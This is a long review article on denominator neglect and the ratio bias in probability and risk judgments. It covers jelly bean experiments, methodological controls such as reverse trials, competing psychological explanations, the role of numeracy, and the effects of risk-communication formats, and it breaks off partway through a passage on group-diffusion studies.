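# Denominator neglect and the ratio bias in judgments of risk

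## The jelly bean experiments and whether the bias survives proper controls

Denominator neglect is the tendency to judge chances by the number of cases that count while giving too little weight to the total number of possible cases. Psychologists have studied it mostly through simple games of chance, the best known of which uses jelly beans. One bowl holds 10 beans, of which 1 is red. A larger bowl holds 100 beans, of which 9 are red. The player picks a bowl, draws one bean without looking and wins a dollar if it is red. The small bowl gives a better chance of winning, 10% compared with 9%, but Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, found that more than half of their players chose the large bowl.

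In "9 out of 100", the numerator is the 9, the cases that count, and the denominator is the 100, the possible cases. *Ratio bias* means judging a probability written with large numbers (10 in 100) as higher than an equal or greater one written with small numbers (1 in 10). *Denominator neglect* means giving too little weight to the denominator when judging or comparing probabilities. Ratio bias is a preference that experimenters can observe, and denominator neglect is a proposed cause of it, though writers often treat the terms as synonyms. Suppose a player must choose between a large bowl with 9 winning beans in 100 and a small bowl with 1 in 10. A player who compares the 9 with the 1 and hardly notices the 100 and the 10 will take the large bowl. So will some players who are careless or who think the experimenter hopes they will. Since the 2000s, researchers have disputed how much of the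 preference remains once experiments control for these other reasons.

### From children's urns to jelly beans

The choice between two urns began as a test for children. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder used it in *The Origin of the Idea of Chance in Children* (1975). According to *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012), Piaget and Inhelder concluded that children cannot reason with proportions until about the age of 11. If so, adults should have no trouble with the choice.

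In *When a Coincidence Is Suspicious* (1989), Miller, Turnbull and McFarland gave adults a story about a child who loves chocolate-chip cookies. The child reaches into a jar, supposedly without peeking, and takes out a chocolate-chip cookie. Some readers were told that the jar held 1 chocolate-chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones, and others that it held 10 and 190. The chance is 1 in 20 in either case, but readers of the story with the single cookie were more suspicious that the child had peeked. Miller and his colleagues attributed this to hindsight. They argued that after an unusual event, people imagine how else things might have gone, and their reaction depends on what comes to mind. If so, people shouldn't show the effect before the draw. Passerini and colleagues point out that in one of the studies, subjects who estimated the likelihood beforehand didn't show it.

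In *Cognitive-Experiential Self-Theory and Subjective Probability* (1992), Kirkpatrick and Epstein asked people to choose, before any bean was drawn, between 1 winner in 10 and 10 winners in 100. Although the odds were the same, most subjects wanted the tray with more winning beans, and many would pay a small sum for it. Dale, Rudski and colleagues put that sum at 10 cents in *Innumeracy and incentives* (2007). The result was weaker when subjects only imagined the bowls. They split almost evenly when the chance of winning was 10%, and showed a clear preference only when the chance of losing was 10%, with 65% avoiding the bowl that had more losing tickets.

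When the odds are equal, choosing the large tray doesn't lower a player's chance of winning, so a preference for it may mean nothing. Denes-Raj and Epstein therefore gave the large bowl worse odds. Their small bowl offered 1 red bean in 10, while their large bowl held fewer than 10 red beans in 100. They told players the probabilities. *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon* (Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval, 2009) reports that when the large bowl had 9 red beans in 100, 61% of players chose it in one experiment and 54% in the other. Nearly half still chose it at 8 in 100, and 40% did at 7 in 100. Even at 5 in 100, half the chance that the small bowl offered, 23% and 34% of players in the two experiments preferred the large bowl.

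On "lose" trials, a red bean cost the player a dollar. The large bowl, with its slightly lower proportion of red beans, was now the better choice, and players showing the ratio bias would avoid it. Denes-Raj and Epstein found similar but less extreme results on these trials, which makes it unlikely that players just liked drawing from a bigger bowl. Players said they knew the probabilities were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans in the bowl. Those who chose badly in the laboratory also reported more gambling in real life. Epstein interpreted these findings as a conflict between an intuitive and a rational system of thought.

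### Objections to the early experiments

Lefebvre and colleagues, writing as experimental economists, objected that the stakes in these studies were tiny. A player who chooses 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 for a dollar gives up one cent on average, and even the $5 prize in one of Denes-Raj and Epstein's conditions raised that loss only to five cents. They also objected that experimenters in this field often told subjects to follow their gut feeling and then watched them choose, which hints at the answer the experimenters hoped for, and that many subjects were psychology students, who know what experiments are like. Passerini and colleagues add that most studies forced a choice, so subjects could not give the correct answer, "no preference", when the odds were equal.

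The most damaging objection is that careless errors can be mistaken for ratio bias. Someone who picks at random takes the worse bowl half the time, and if the worse bowl is always the one with more winning beans, each of those errors is counted as ratio bias. Carelessness alone cannot push the figure much past 50%, so the 61% at 9 in 100 suggests a preference for the large bowl. But 54% is close to what random choice would produce, and the 23% at 5 in 100 could be entirely due to inattention.

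### Reverse trials

Researchers can control for ordinary error by adding reverse trials, in which the large-number option is better, such as 1 in 10 against 13 in 100. The ratio bias cannot explain why someone would pick the small-number option in these trials, so the frequency of that mistake measures ordinary error.

In a simple model of the comparison, people automatically choose the larger numerator in a share *b* of choices and pick the wrong option at a rate *e* in the rest. When the small-number option is better, the share of wrong choices is *b* + (1 − *b*)*e*. On reverse trials, where the large-number option is better, choosing the larger numerator gives the right answer, so the share of wrong choices is only (1 − *b*)*e*. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *b*, the bias.

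Dale and colleagues ran such a test on students at an American college. Each student played 300 rounds on a computer, choosing between an urn of 10 marbles and an urn of 100 whose chance of a red marble was one to three percentage points higher or lower. Students chose wrongly 41.0% of the time when the small urn was better and 24.5% when the large urn was better. The bias was real, but well over half of the apparent bias was ordinary error. The bias also shrank over the rounds. Paying students 10 cents per red marble made them more accurate without reducing the bias, although perfect play would have earned only about 30 cents more in total than random play.

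Lefebvre and colleagues gave 166 students in Rotterdam a series of choices modelled on Denes-Raj and Epstein's, with strict anonymity and, for some of them, a larger prize of €80. When the worse urn offered a 9 in 100 chance of winning, 23% chose it, far below the earlier 61% and 54%. It made no difference whether the money was real or imaginary, so the economists credited the anonymity. That is a guess, because the comparison runs across different countries and decades, and nobody randomly assigned students to be watched or left alone.

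Their experiment in Lyon included reverse trials. Each of 78 engineering and business students made 25 choices in random order and played one of them for a prize of €2 to €12, or ten times as much. They chose the wrong urn 7.19% of the time when the small urn was better and 9.61% of the time when the large urn was better, a difference well within chance. When the odds were equal, they chose the large urn 47% of the time, compared with 68% for the Rotterdam students. The results were the same when the prizes were ten times larger.

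Bourdin and Vetschera (2018), in *Factors influencing the ratio bias*, combined reverse trials with an option to declare the two lotteries equal. Their 136 business students in Vienna completed 27 problems, and the five students with the most points won €50 vouchers. The bias still appeared, with 30.75% wrong choices when the small-number lottery was better and 21.08% on reverse trials. When the odds were equal, 52% correctly said so, 27% preferred the large numbers and 21% the small ones. The bias was strongest at small probabilities, around one in ten, which most earlier studies had used.

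| Study | Wrong when the small-number option was better | Wrong when the large-number option was better | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale and colleagues | 41.0% | 24.5% | 16.5 |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Lyon | 7.19% | 9.61% | −2.4 |
| Bourdin and Vetschera | 30.75% | 21.08% | 9.7 |

Lefebvre's sample is small, but only about 7% of all choices were wrong, which is too few for a bias of the size that Dale found. It is harder to tell what removed the bias, because the Lyon students differed from earlier subjects in their training, pay, anonymity and order of choices, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The experiment also had only four reverse trials.

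The Vienna result also has a weakness, because Bourdin and Vetschera told students to trust their gut and not deliberate for long, which is the instruction Lefebvre and colleagues object to. Haste alone should produce mistakes in both directions, so it does not explain the gap between 31% and 21%. But it may bring out a bias that people would resist if they stopped to think.

In Bourdin and Vetschera's data, mistakes on reverse trials had practically no correlation with mistakes on the other problems, whereas plain carelessness should have produced both. Nine students preferred the small numbers on all nine reverse trials and never showed the usual ratio bias. Some people seem to prefer small numbers as consistently as others prefer large ones. If so, the difference in the table is a net figure that understates how many people the format sways.

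### A sentence in the instructions

Passerini and colleagues looked at the wording of the problems. One well-known vignette describes two lotteries, one with 1 winning number in 1,000 and the other with 10 in 10,000, and asks which a friend should enter. The question follows a remark that the proportions are identical but that "you may have the feeling" that a win is less likely in one of them. They thought this remark encourages readers to disregard the arithmetic.

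When they removed the sentence, the share of students who judged the lotteries equal rose from 45% to 87%. Adding a "no preference" option while keeping the sentence made no significant difference. In a jelly bean problem, the corresponding sentence told students that many people prefer one of the trays although the odds are the same. Removing it raised correct answers from 26% to 77.5% when the problem was in words and from 30% to 72.5% when it was in pictures. Kirkpatrick and Epstein's folded-ticket problem has no such sentence, but adding a "no preference" option there made a large difference. About half of the students who had to choose volunteered that they had no preference. When the form offered that option, choices in line with the bias fell from 44% to zero for a 10% chance of winning, and from 81% to 10% for a 10% chance of losing.

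These results cast doubt on the equal-odds studies, whose subjects may simply have answered the question they thought they had heard. They are less relevant to the bowl with 9 red beans in 100, because the two options in all of Passerini's problems were equally good, so no one had to prefer a worse chance to show the bias. Bourdin and Vetschera, however, offered an "equal" option and still found more mistakes in favour of large numbers.

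### One format at a time

All the choices between urns use a within-subject design, in which each person sees both formats. Outside the laboratory, people usually see a risk in only one format. Health researchers, including Yamagishi in a 1997 study of mortality figures, had begun to draw lessons for risk communication from the ratio bias. Lefebvre and colleagues argued that the relevant test is a between-subject design, in which each person sees only one format.

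They ran three such tests in Lyon. In the cleanest one, students stated the guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a 10% chance at a prize. The chance was written as 1/10, 10/100 or 100/1000. Scaled to a €100 prize, the average answers were €14.50, €12.65 and €12.94. The differences were not significant, and the average was highest for 1/10, the reverse of a ratio bias.

The other two tests gave less clear results. When students decided how much to invest in a risky project, those with low stakes showed a ratio bias at the edge of significance (*p* = 0.05), and those with high stakes did not. An insurance task showed a weaker sign of the bias at low stakes (*p* = 0.07), but it disappeared when the analysis excluded the nearly half of students who never switched between buying and refusing as the price rose. The investment result also has another possible explanation. The chances of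 success were 7/100, 59/1000 and 423/10000, so the larger numbers went with lower probabilities. Students who barely distinguished 7% from 4% would have invested too much in the projects with larger numbers, whatever the format.

With only 16 to 31 students per format, these tests could have missed a modest effect, so they do not settle whether a single large-number format misleads people. The cookie jar study, in which each reader saw one version, is still evidence that such a format can at least change how suspicious an event looks.

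### Later replications

Since then researchers have mostly asked when the bias appears. Stone, Parker and Townsend (2018), in *Distinguishing the Ratio Bias from Unsystematic Error*, set out conditions for the bias and measured it separately from unsystematic error. The bias was weaker when both options used fairly large numbers, when the story involved lottery tickets instead of balls in a bin, and when subjects saw a physical display. Stone and colleagues report that none of these changes reduced unsystematic error, which is good evidence that the two are different. Bourdin, Engin and Vetschera (2021), in *Is there more than one ratio bias?*, let subjects say that they could not decide. They found no uniform bias toward large numbers, and the direction of people's errors depended on the probabilities.

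Reverse trials also appear in standard tests. In *Denominator Neglect*, Helmer (2026) analysed a task from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Players choose between lotteries of gold and silver coins. The task mixes "conflict" choices, where the lottery with more gold coins has worse odds, with "harmony" choices, where it has better odds.

In the largest recent replication, *Ratio Bias Across Cultures and Disciplines*, Baumeister, Streicher and Lermer (2025) ran the same experiment with students in Germany, Turkey and Italy, using physical, written and graphical versions. Across six studies and 1,338 participants, students with less exposure to probabilities made significantly more choices in line with the ratio bias. This may partly explain why engineering and business students in Lyon showed no bias, while the psychology students in the early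 experiments showed so much.

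## Why the denominator is neglected, and by whom

Students with little exposure to probability show more ratio bias, but ignorance doesn't fully explain it, because players in Denes-Raj and Epstein's experiments chose the large bowl even though they knew it had the worse odds. Psychologists have two main explanations. Seymour Epstein thought such players understand the odds but follow a feeling instead. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd think people who compare the winning beans lose track of the full set.

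### A feeling against a calculation

Epstein's explanation comes from his cognitive-experiential self-theory, a general theory of personality (Epstein, 1994, *American Psychologist*). In this theory, people process information with two systems that operate at the same time. The experiential system is fast and automatic. It works with images, stories and memories, and people notice its results as feelings. The rational system is slow and deliberate, and works with abstract symbols and rules of logic. A probability is a relation between two numbers, so comparing probabilities requires the rational system. The experiential system responds to concrete counts, such as the number of red beans in a bowl.

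When the choice is between a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 and a large bowl with 9 in 100, the rational system favours the small bowl because its odds are better (10% against 9%), while the experiential system favours the large bowl because it holds more red beans. The player's choice is a compromise that depends on the strength of each system. The theory therefore predicts that players can state the odds correctly and still want the large bowl, and that fewer will choose it as its odds get worse. It also predicts that players will choose better when they try to be logical than when they follow their feelings.

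Two of Denes-Raj and Epstein's results fit the theory but are not strong evidence for it. Players said that more red beans felt like a better chance, but those who had just chosen badly may have talked about feelings to excuse the choice. Fewer players chose the large bowl when it held only 5 red beans, but ordinary errors also become rarer as the gap between two options widens.

Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006) compare the attraction of the large bowl with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, even to someone who has measured them. If the comparison is right, lessons about ratios might help people resist the large bowl without making it less attractive.

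### Losing track of the whole class

Fuzzy-trace theory is Reyna and Brainerd's theory of memory and reasoning. They propose that people store both exact details (verbatim) and bottom-line meaning (gist), and reason mostly with gist. Reyna and Brainerd applied the theory to the ratio bias in *Numeracy, ratio bias, and denominator neglect in judgments of risk and probability* (2008). In their account, the difficulty is that the classes overlap. The 9 red beans are the winners, but they are also part of the 100, so a player has to think of them in both roles. With 1 in 10 against 9 in 100, the error develops as follows:

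1. The player attends to the red beans, because they are the ones that win.
2. The full set of beans, which includes the red ones, drops out of attention.
3. The player extracts a simple gist from what is left: the large bowl has more winners.
4. The player knows that the chance of winning depends on the winners as a share of all the beans, but does not think of this principle or applies it to the wrong classes.

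A player can confuse the classes and still choose the right bowl. Comparing winners with losers, instead of with the total, gives 1 to 9 for the small bowl and 9 to 91 for the large one, which still favours the small bowl. To prefer the large bowl, a player must also give the losing beans too little weight.

Children make a similar mistake with class inclusion, the relation between a class and a larger class that contains it. A researcher shows a child some cows and a smaller number of horses, and asks whether there are more cows or more animals. Young children often answer that there are more cows. According to the fuzzy-trace theory explanation in *The class inclusion question*, the child understands that cows are animals, but the fact that there are more cows than horses stands out more. The child answers from that comparison and doesn't use the principle that the more inclusive class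 must be the larger one.

The parallel has limits, because the question about animals needs no arithmetic, whereas 10% and 9% are so close that an adult has to compare the ratios exactly. Reyna and Brainerd's argument also relies largely on the resemblance between the ratio bias and other errors with overlapping classes, such as mistakes with conditional probabilities.

To reduce denominator neglect, Reyna and Brainerd propose showing the winners, the losers and the total separately, so that people don't have to disentangle them. Icon arrays do this for medical risks. If this works, however, Epstein could also explain why, because a picture makes the denominator as concrete as the numerator.

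A reminder should also help if people know the ratio principle but fail to think of it. *An indirect debiasing method* (2019) tested this, beginning with the jelly bean task, and reports that priming people with the idea of probability reduced their errors in judging likelihoods. This fits fuzzy-trace theory's claim that people know the principle but don't use it, although a reminder might equally strengthen the rational side of Epstein's compromise.

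People sometimes give the denominator too much weight instead of neglecting it. In *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009), people judged themselves less likely to suffer a health threat when more people were exposed to it, even though the researchers stated the probability. Attention can explain both errors, because a question draws attention to its subject, whether that is a crowd or red beans. Epstein's theory can also explain both if a large crowd feels safe.

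### Whether people notice the conflict

The two explanations differ most clearly on whether someone who chooses the wrong bowl should notice a conflict. They should notice some conflict if a feeling overrides a correct calculation, but not if they have lost track of the denominator, because then they have only one answer in mind.

Psychologists test this by comparing conflict trials, in which the larger numerator is the worse choice, with reverse trials, in which it is the better one. Choosing between 1 in 10 and 9 in 100 (a conflict trial) takes about the same arithmetic as choosing between 1 in 10 and 11 in 100 (a reverse trial), so if people take longer over the conflict trial, they must have registered something about the ratios. *Analytic and heuristic processes in the detection and resolution of conflict* (2016) reports that earlier research found such a delay. In an experiment, Bonner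 and Newell (2010) found it even among the people who made the most biased choices, and concluded that these people detect the conflict but fail to resolve it.

An average delay is weak evidence about any particular mistake, because people who often choose wrongly also get some conflict trials right, and the delay may come from those trials. It is better to compare how long people take to give wrong answers on conflict trials with how long they take to give right answers on reverse trials. The 2016 paper also cites research in which a sizable proportion of biased reasoners failed to detect the conflict in ratio-bias problems. Some people therefore seem to err despite detecting the conflict, and others without detecting it.

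The same paper describes an experiment meant to measure the feeling and the calculation separately. Seventy students at Indiana University made 180 choices between a tray of 10 jelly beans and a tray of 100. Half of the students were asked which tray most people would choose, and the other half which tray completely logical people would choose. Students who answered for "most people" were wrong on 27.5% of conflict trials and 10.9% of reverse trials. Those who answered for "logical people" were wrong on 6.9% and 10.0%, so they showed no ratio bias.

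The researchers assumed that a student compares the ratios correctly with probability *C* and otherwise takes the larger numerator with probability *H*. On a conflict trial, the student picks the larger numerator only after failing to compare the ratios correctly, so the probability is *H*(1 − *C*). On a reverse trial, a correct comparison also leads to the larger numerator, so the probability is *C* + *H*(1 − *C*). Subtracting the conflict figure from the reverse figure leaves *C*. For the "most people" group, *C* is 0.891 − 0.275, or about 0.62, and *H* is 0.275 divided by 0.384, or about 0.72.

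The paper reports that the instruction to be logical raised *C* and left *H* unchanged, as Epstein's theory would predict if the feeling persists while people overrule it. But the finding about *H* is fragile. Fourteen students made no errors on conflict trials, nine of them in the "logical people" group, and the researchers assigned each a small error rate to estimate *H*. When *H* is calculated from the group averages instead, it falls from 0.72 to about 0.41 under the logical instruction, and a value of 0.5 would mean no preference for either numerator. The students made so few errors under that instruction that it is hard to tell whether the attraction was still there.

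Whether people notice a conflict may also depend on the problem. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) compared three kinds of probability problem, not including the ratio bias, and found that fewer people detected a conflict as the problems became more complex. People were also inconsistent in detecting conflict from one kind of problem to another. The same person might therefore feel torn over two bowls of beans but have no doubts about a misleading medical statistic, so it would be a mistake to divide people into those who notice conflict and those who don't.

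### Who makes the error

Numeracy is skill in understanding and using numbers, especially proportions and probabilities, and short tests can measure it. Ellen Peters and colleagues showed in 2006 that less numerate adults were more likely to prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10. In *Numeracy and risk perception*, Peters describes another experiment from the same research, about Mr. Jones, a psychiatric patient due for discharge. Some people read that, of every 100 similar patients, "10%" would commit an act of violence, and others read that "10" would. Less numerate people gave him an average risk rating of 2.5 when they read the percentage and 3.7 when they read the count. For more numerate people, the averages were 3.9 and 3.8. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for a proxy for intelligence, although the analysis covered only 46 people.

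Peters's explanation is that numerate people convert one format into the other, so they have both in mind whichever one they read. With the bowls, they would turn 9 in 100 into 9% and 1 in 10 into 10%, which makes the comparison easy. Less numerate people would have only the original numbers to compare.

In *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024) gave 172 American undergraduates 18 choices between trays of marbles, half of them reverse trials. The students then made a real choice between a 10% and a 9% chance of winning a candy bar. In the real choice, 27% of the more numerate half chose the worse tray, compared with 48% of the less numerate half. Guessing would produce about 48%, so this result does not show that less numerate students were attracted to the larger number.

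The 18 trials are more informative. Numeracy predicted accuracy on conflict trials, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a college admissions test, but it did not significantly predict accuracy on reverse trials. This suggests that numeracy protects against the ratio bias in particular, not just against careless mistakes. But the contrast is less sharp than the difference in significance suggests. Each additional point on the numeracy test was associated with 3.65 percentage points more accuracy on conflict trials and 1.95 on reverse trials, and each estimate has a standard error of about 1.3.

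The gap between people with low and high numeracy is larger for medical statistics. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (2012) describes a problem in which 80 of 800 untreated patients died, compared with 5 of 100 patients who took a drug. The drug halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%, but a reader who compares 80 deaths with 5 will think it did far more. When people saw only the numbers, 71% of those with low numeracy overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

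Education does not remove the error. Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero (2014), in *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, tested 5,408 Dutch adults, 3,990 recruited through a newspaper article about statistics and 1,418 through a national numeracy survey. Half of the newspaper group had more than one degree. Participants read that 80 of 800 people who did not take a drug died after a heart attack, compared with 16 of 100 who took it, and rated how helpful the drug was. The death rate was 10% without the drug and 16% with it, so the drug did not help. About a quarter of the newspaper group got this wrong.

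Scores on the Berlin Numeracy Test, which asks two or three probability questions and adjusts their difficulty to the person's answers, predicted who got it right. In the newspaper group, the standardized coefficient was a modest 0.19 after Ghazal and colleagues controlled for age, gender and education, and numeracy added about 3% to the variance explained. Education mattered even less, and its coefficient fell from 0.09 to 0.045 once the analysis included numeracy.

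Inattention probably also explains some of the apparent denominator neglect in online surveys. In *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* (2017), people who passed a test of whether they had read the instructions chose the better odds 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who failed it.

### Arithmetic or longer deliberation

Numerate people might do better because they are better at arithmetic or because they think for longer. Ghazal and colleagues argue that nearly all of their participants could do the sums, so the differences must come from deliberation and from how accurately people judge their own answers. Among the newspaper readers, 27% of the least numerate were overconfident about their answer to the drug question, compared with 8% of the most numerate. Confidence statistically accounted for part of the link between numeracy and accuracy.

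This evidence cannot show that better self-monitoring caused the better answers. Participants rated their confidence after they had judged the drug, so a correct calculation may have produced both the right answer and well-founded confidence in it. Ghazal and colleagues recorded time only for a separate page of financial questions. On that page, more numerate newspaper readers took slightly longer (a correlation of 0.07), and time explained a small part of their advantage. In the survey group, the same pattern was too weak to be statistically significant.

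Corser and colleagues timed students' ratio-bias choices. Numeracy and decision time each predicted accuracy on conflict trials when analyzed together, and neither changed the effect of the other. More numerate students took a little longer, but they also did better than less numerate students who took the same time. On each student's first conflict trial, numeracy still predicted the choice but time did not. The best available evidence therefore suggests that numeracy does not work mainly through longer deliberation.

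Thinking for longer does not always help, either. In another of Corser's tasks, students predicted six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones. The best strategy is to say "red" every time, and the students who used it tended to answer faster. Corser and colleagues suggest that a person who understands that the rolls are independent has nothing left to work out. When two ratios are close, even someone who knows how to compare them still has to do the comparison.

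Numerate people's advantage may not come from arithmetic alone, because numeracy tests measure several skills at once. Liberali, Reyna, Furlan and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, compared these tests with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. In a study that included a ratio-bias task for 190 American undergraduates, they concluded that the reflection test is not just another numeracy scale and that different aspects of numeracy predict different biases. The aspects they identified include multiplication, proportional reasoning, monitoring one's own thinking and grasping the gist of relative size.

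Other researchers dispute the distinction. Sinayev and Peters argued that the reflection test mainly measures numeric ability, and that this ability explains why people who do well on it make better decisions, according to a commentary by Pennycook and Ross (2016), *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*. There is also evidence that people often reach the right answer without first making a quick mistake and then correcting it. In work by Bago and De Neys, cited by Corser and colleagues, people answered the bat-and-ball problem once by intuition and again after reflection, and most of those who ended with the right answer had given it the first time. Practised people may likewise see that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10 without having to suppress a wrong intuition.

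### The coin lotteries and forecasting

Researchers have since used the Forecasting Research Institute's choices between lotteries of gold and silver coins in a search for good forecasters. It can take months or years to learn whether someone's predictions are accurate, so Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, looked for short tests that could predict accuracy. They gave a battery of cognitive tests to 170 people and later to another 1,194. Participants also forecast time series on subjects such as economics and politics, with 15 series in the smaller study and 36 in the larger one.

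Merkle and colleagues then simulated a procedure that picks the most informative next test for each person, based on their scores so far. It always began with a version of the coin task, which takes only two or three minutes. Scores on this task alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy, so they explained more than a quarter of the variation in accuracy between people. The correlation for the full battery was about 0.7.

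This does not show that denominator neglect makes people bad forecasters. The coin task was selected because it was informative about general performance on the whole battery. Scores on it correlated at about 0.65 with cognitive reflection, 0.58 with a test of abstract patterns, and only about 0.25 with the Berlin Numeracy Test. The task Helmer analysed contains 24 conflict choices and 24 harmony choices, which are reverse trials. The number of correct answers across all 48 would reflect care and general ability as well as resistance to large numerators. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to test whether the difference between a person's conflict and harmony scores predicts forecasting accuracy.

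## Risks stated as counts of people, and pictures that show the whole group

Doctors, newspapers and government agencies often state risks as counts of people, such as deaths per 10,000. Someone who reads such a figure usually judges how worrying one risk is, rather than choosing between two bowls. If people neglect the denominator here too, a writer can make a danger seem larger by stating the same rate per 10,000 people instead of per 100.

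### Larger populations and longer periods

In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi gave people death rates for well-known causes of death and asked them to rate how risky each cause was. He varied the rates and stated them as deaths per 100 or per 10,000 people. Each person rated causes in both formats. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, report that ratings were consistently higher when deaths were stated per 10,000, whatever the actual rate. People rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate, equal to 2,414 out of 10,000, is nearly twice as high.

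The questionnaire's layout may have contributed to this result. According to Price and Matthews, Yamagishi listed the number of deaths beside each cause but gave the population size only once, in the opening instructions. Some people may have forgotten it by the time they rated the later causes. The study therefore applies best to tables and articles that mention the denominator once and then list only counts. In *Foreground:background salience*, Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003) also cite an earlier experiment by Halpern, Blackman and Salzman (1989), which varied the two numbers in a similar way and found no effect.

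Bonner and Newell describe a study of medical choices by Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006). People who read a treatment's risk as deaths per 100 accepted the treatment until the chance of dying reached 37.1%, but those who read it as deaths per 1,000 accepted it only up to 17.6%. Each group apparently saw only one format, so this result conflicts with the Lyon experiments, which found no clear bias under that condition.

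A period of time can also act as a denominator. In Australia, cancer killed about 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year. Bonner and Newell had 48 students in Sydney rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once with daily figures and once with yearly figures, about a week apart. On average, the students rated all 11 causes higher with yearly figures, and the overall average was 14.5, compared with 13.2 for daily figures. Some psychologists had expected daily figures to be more alarming, because events that are close in time feel more concrete. Of the 48 students, 18 did give higher ratings on average to the daily figures.

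The longer period is sometimes more informative. Stone and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein on driving without a seat belt. Some people read that the chance of a disabling injury was 0.00001 per trip, and others that it was 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The figures agree if a driver makes about 40,000 trips, because 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000 is about 0.33. People who read the 50-year figure were more inclined to avoid the risk. This may not be a bias, because a driver who never wears a seat belt faces the risk on all 40,000 trips. The yearly cancer figure, by contrast, describes the same death rate as the daily figure.

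Readers can also overlook how much activity produced a count. *The Denominator Blindness Effect* reports an experiment in which 422 adults eligible for jury service judged whether companies had been reckless. They considered the number of accidents but seemed to ignore the scale of a company's operations. A large company with a good safety record can have more accidents than a small, careless one, so jurors who think this way could punish the safer company.

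### Counts that call up images

A count can seem more alarming than a percentage even when both describe the same risk. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether patients are dangerous. One of their cases was James Jones, the psychiatric patient from the numeracy experiment. Some clinicians read that patients like him had a 20% probability of committing a violent act in the first months after discharge. Others read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would do so. Peters (2020), in *Affect and Deliberation*, reports that 21.3% of clinicians given the percentage would have refused to discharge him, compared with 40.6% of those given the count.

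Slovic and colleagues attributed this gap to the more frightening images that counts evoke. An attraction to large numbers cannot explain it, because "20%" means 20 in every 100. Peters lists some of the thoughts that people wrote down about a similar case, such as "Very few people are violent" for "10%" and "Some guy going crazy and killing people" for "1 out of 10". These are selected examples, so they illustrate the imagery explanation but don't test it.

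Daniel Kahneman made this explanation widely known in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he argues that people neglect the denominator because they can easily imagine the affected cases but not the unaffected majority. One of his examples is a vaccine that permanently disables 0.001% of the children who receive it. The risk seems tiny as a percentage, but when it is described as one disabled child in 100,000, readers picture that child and give little thought to the 99,999 who are unharmed.

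Slovic also found that when clinicians made their own estimates, those who used a frequency scale gave lower likelihoods on average than those who used a probability scale. Yet at any given likelihood, the frequency group judged the patient to pose a higher risk. The frequency format seems to have made a given likelihood feel more dangerous without raising the estimates themselves.

If counts influence judgments by evoking images, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. *Communicating Violence Risk* tested counts and vivid descriptions in a survey of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Both made only the psychologists who worked in forensic facilities more cautious about releasing a patient. This supports the explanation, but doesn't show why counts failed to affect the other psychologists. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini,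 Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) found that the format of an expert's testimony made no difference to mock jurors' decisions about sentencing or release. The jurors mostly followed the expert's opinion.

The effect also appears with medicines. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) includes an experiment with four scenarios. In three of them, people thought they were more likely to suffer side effects when they read the risks as frequencies instead of percentages. The difference was larger for more common side effects. The experiment provides little evidence about rare ones, however, because people could answer only in whole percentages, and the stated risks for two of the medicines were 0.1% and 0.01%.

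### When the smaller numbers seem riskier

Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found that people judged medical risks to be larger, and worried more about them, when the risks were in the 1-in-X format, which fixes the numerator at one. This is the opposite of what would happen if people judged a risk only by its numerator, because 5 in 1,000 would then always seem larger than 1 in 200, although both are 0.5%.

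Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate this in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*. They found no significant effect in three of their five experiments. When they combined their results with those of Pighin's team, giving 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, the 1-in-X format raised judgments by 0.42 standard deviations. This is a moderate effect, but smaller than in the original experiments. Highly numerate people were as susceptible to it as others, although they are less susceptible to the ratio bias.

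*Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) found the 1-in-X effect outside medicine and offered an emotional explanation. A single case is easier to picture and feel for than a group, so the "1" may have extra influence on judgments. A comment Peters quotes about Mr. Jones, "He could be the 1 out of 10", fits this idea. Kahneman's account is therefore compatible with the effect if one imagined person is more vivid than five.

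Another exception is the group-diffusion effect, the tendency to feel safer from a threat when more people are exposed to it. Yamaguchi, who first showed it in Japan, thought people apply a rule of safety in numbers even where it doesn't hold. But when Price and Matthews replaced health threats with lotteries, larger groups made people feel less likely to lose $50 and also less likely to win it, and safety in numbers wouldn't explain the second result.

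Price and Matthews proposed that people give too much weight to whichever number stands out. They tested this by giving 88 students descriptions of health threats that always included the probability of harm, 10% or 30%:

- Some students also read how many people were exposed (10, 100 or 1,000). They judged their own risk to be lower as that number rose.
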